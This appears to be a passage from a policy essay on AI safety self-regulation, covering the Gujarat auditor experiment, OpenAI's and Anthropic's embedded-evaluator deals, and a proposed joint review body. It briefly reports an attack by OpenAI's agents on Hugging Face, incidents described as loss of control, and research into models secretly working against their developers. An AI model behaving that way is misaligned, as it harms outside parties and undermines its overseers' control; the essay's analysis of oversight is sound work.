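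Competition need not make an industry less safe, though. About half of American reactors later passed to companies that sold power at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman found that safety improved after these transfers. A reactor that breaks down earns nothing, so the companies had a financial reason to run their reactors safely. An AI developer may have the opposite incentive when another month of testing would let a rival launch first.

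The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered the INPO model for offshore drilling, another competitive industry. In *Safety is not proprietary*, it called for more effective government oversight and for the industry to transform its own safety culture. *BP Deepwater Horizon*, Morse's summary for British railway companies, stresses that the commission wanted a self-policing body like INPO as a "supplement" to regulation. The commission also thought the American Petroleum Institute was a less reliable author of safety standards because it was the industry's main lobbyist. A joint AI body should therefore leave lobbying to its members.

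### The Gujarat experiment

INPO's member utilities funded it but could not choose a lenient inspector. AI developers do choose their evaluators, as factories in the Indian state of Gujarat once chose their pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when factories no longer choose their auditors.

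Under the existing system, a plant hired and paid an auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. An auditor who reported a violation might not get the job again. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulates (soot and dust), they reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made these changes:

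1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
3. They sent a second team to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the normal differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

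These plants got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much each one contributed. A simple calculation suggests why the combination may work better than re-checks alone. Suppose a friendly report is worth $1 million in future business to an AI evaluator, and a second team repeats one report in five and catches every false one. To make lying unprofitable, the penalty for being caught would have to exceed $5 million. If the evaluator cannot influence who hires it next, a friendly report is worth far less, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

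A joint body could copy most of this by drawing evaluators by lot and paying them from its general budget, as proposed earlier. There are so few evaluation organisations that a draw might sometimes have only two candidates.

The Gujarat result is less certain to hold for AI, for two reasons. First, a second reading from a chimney measures nearly the same thing as the first, but two honest teams may get different behaviour from the same model. A different answer alone would prove little, so the re-checks would need to look for carelessness or bias in the method. Second, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant. More truthful reports on AI models might change much less if nobody had the power to act on them.

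### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In an embedded evaluation, evaluators work inside the developer, with access to its systems and staff. Sam Altman pledged on September 12, 2026 that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", matching a commitment by Anthropic. On November 16 OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz describes many of the terms on his blog, thezvi.

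| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, on questions agreed with OpenAI |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run at first |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
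| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The access is still considerable. Depending on the task, assessors can use unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR can decide what to look for within its one training run. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

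Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed public terms. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to hide data just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its two public reports, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects them.

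The attestation rule covers what Apollo learns from OpenAI employees. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof, such as a log. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming the fact. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the report, but it cannot publish the engineer's claim.

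Such a rule is understandable, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But when no written proof exists, it lets OpenAI decide whether an embarrassing fact reaches the public. Each report should therefore at least state how many attestations Apollo requested and how many OpenAI refused.

### Does OpenAI's programme meet the September pledge?

Critics say OpenAI's new safety program does not earn trust. According to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved, and must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its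 team. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that it expects these relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. OpenAI has a reasonable security argument for moving slowly, because each outsider's account gives attackers another way in. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

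The dispute has become more bitter since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October. Two of them had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They alleged that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). One of them, Mikita Balesni, worried that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI named in November. Whoever is right about the dismissals, remaining employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor anything awkward.

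On any ordinary reading, the November terms fall short of "employee-like access", because an employee can usually talk to colleagues without asking permission and follow a problem into another team. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The programme is still worth having, and OpenAI could yet keep the pledge, because Altman gave no deadline. The pledge would be easier to judge if OpenAI published a deadline.

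### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic announced its own arrangement with METR on October 15. The terms are closer to what both companies had promised.

| Term | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams |
| Off limits | What OpenAI withholds for security, property or technical reasons | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
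| Talking to staff | Approved staff, with others on request | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| Publication | OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence | Anthropic has no veto but may require narrowly defined redactions |
| Disputed redactions | Apollo may explain their effect | METR may publicly question them |

These terms were not easy to reach. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The terms apply only to METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and an evaluator in the lowest, such as SecureBio, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Another evaluator, Faculty, belongs to Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's tools. Accenture and Anthropic have also each committed at least $1 billion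 to work on new safeguards together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look a little more independent than it is, because a bank can't choose its examiners or end their access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer at all. He argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, and that whatever they didn't reach would go unreviewed.

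The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his point. METR and Redwood Research staff spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. The team deserves credit for admitting this problem, which no redaction policy would have fixed.

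Both companies chose their assessors, so neither arrangement passes the Gujarat test. METR relies on donations, so neither company can threaten its salaries, but METR can't do this work without access to their models. An evaluator may soften a finding to keep that access, as pollution auditors did to keep clients.

A joint body could remove part of this pressure by assigning the assessors and setting the same terms for all members. METR has shown that a common process is feasible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that no company had removed anything important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Readers can compare four rivals covered by the same statement, which is impossible when each company negotiates its own terms.

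### The case against self-regulation

Besides mandatory reviews, Yoshua Bengio wants independent audits of the companies' claims. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has founded a nonprofit called AVERI to campaign for such audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

Some critics of Anthropic's arrangement worry partly about money. They compare it to accounting, where auditors have missed frauds at clients that paid them well. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year. The records of Responsible Care and FINRA are further reasons to doubt that an industry will be strict with itself.

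A private scheme can also delay a law by making it seem unnecessary. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, found that American companies cut toxic emissions faster in states where environmental groups had more members, which made stricter rules a more serious threat. Companies appear to improve their conduct partly to avoid regulation. The public may benefit if the improvement is real and arrives sooner than a law would have, but it loses out if the threat fades and the companies relax their efforts.

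Other critics care more about who has the right to decide. Nick Clegg faced this question at Facebook, which set up an independent Oversight Board to rule on its decisions about users' posts. When the company referred its suspension of Donald Trump to the board in 2021, Clegg wrote that it would be better to make such decisions under frameworks agreed by democratically accountable lawmakers. By the same reasoning, a few AI companies should not decide what level of risk everyone else must accept. Bill Gates argued in *The risks of AI are real but manageable* (2023) that governments need to build their own AI expertise to write informed laws. If governments relied on a joint body for all their technical knowledge, they would struggle to tell when it was wrong.

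Public authorities can also force companies to disclose information. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He still has to prove that, but a court can order OpenAI to hand over its records, which no voluntary body can do.

Supporters of a joint body answer that Congress hasn't passed a law and that dangerous models are arriving anyway. Clegg made a similar point in 2021, when he said that Facebook could not avoid some decisions without such laws. A private body can also hire scarce experts at market salaries and change a test in a week. If a law does come, the government could take over the body's working tests and trained evaluators.

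Few supporters want a joint body to replace government permanently, so the two sides disagree less than it may seem. They differ over what should happen in the meantime, and over whether companies that promise to accept binding rules later will still want them then. The critics have the stronger case on enforcement, but the supporters have the stronger case on testing for now, because someone has to develop the methods and the government's testing centre is in poor shape. A joint body could answer Bengio by publishing a timetable for giving up its temporary powers.

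### A first-year programme

A new body won't review enough models in its first year to prove itself through verdicts alone. If it reviewed ten, the honest reviewers in the earlier example would still have about a one in five chance of finding nothing to block. It should therefore begin by testing its own ability.

To test the body's evaluators, members could supply 40 older models or model versions, 20 with a known dangerous flaw and 20 without. Evaluators would examine them without knowing which were which, and academics with no ties to the members would hold the answers. If evaluators caught 18 of the 20 flawed models, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would run from about 68% to 99%. That range is wide, but the public would learn more from it than from a statement of principles. The body should publish the result even if it is poor.

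| Months | What the body does | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Publishes its by-laws, test methods, directors' interests and definition of a serious incident | Whether the rules existed before the first dispute |
| 2–4 | Runs the blind test on 40 older models | Detection rate and false alarms |
| 3–4 | Agrees one set of access and redaction terms for all members | Whether any member got special treatment |
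| 5–10 | Reviews about ten new models, at least one from each founder, with evaluators assigned by lot and paid from a common fund | Verdicts, dissents and refused attestations |
| 5–11 | Has a second team repeat at least two of the reviews, chosen at random | Disagreements between the teams |
| 12 | Publishes its record and a draft law that would make reviews mandatory | Early incidents, and whether members support the draft |

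The forecasts for the last few models would not be due for grading until the second year, and the body should set their publication dates in advance. It should also give government testers the full results of every review, including results it cannot publish.

The founders should decide beforehand what would count as failure. Reasonable examples are a detection rate below 70% in the blind test, a founder that releases a model before the body reaches its verdict, or a member that refuses access and suffers no consequence. In any of these cases, the body should stop issuing clearances until it has fixed the problem, and the independent directors should send Congress their account of what went wrong.
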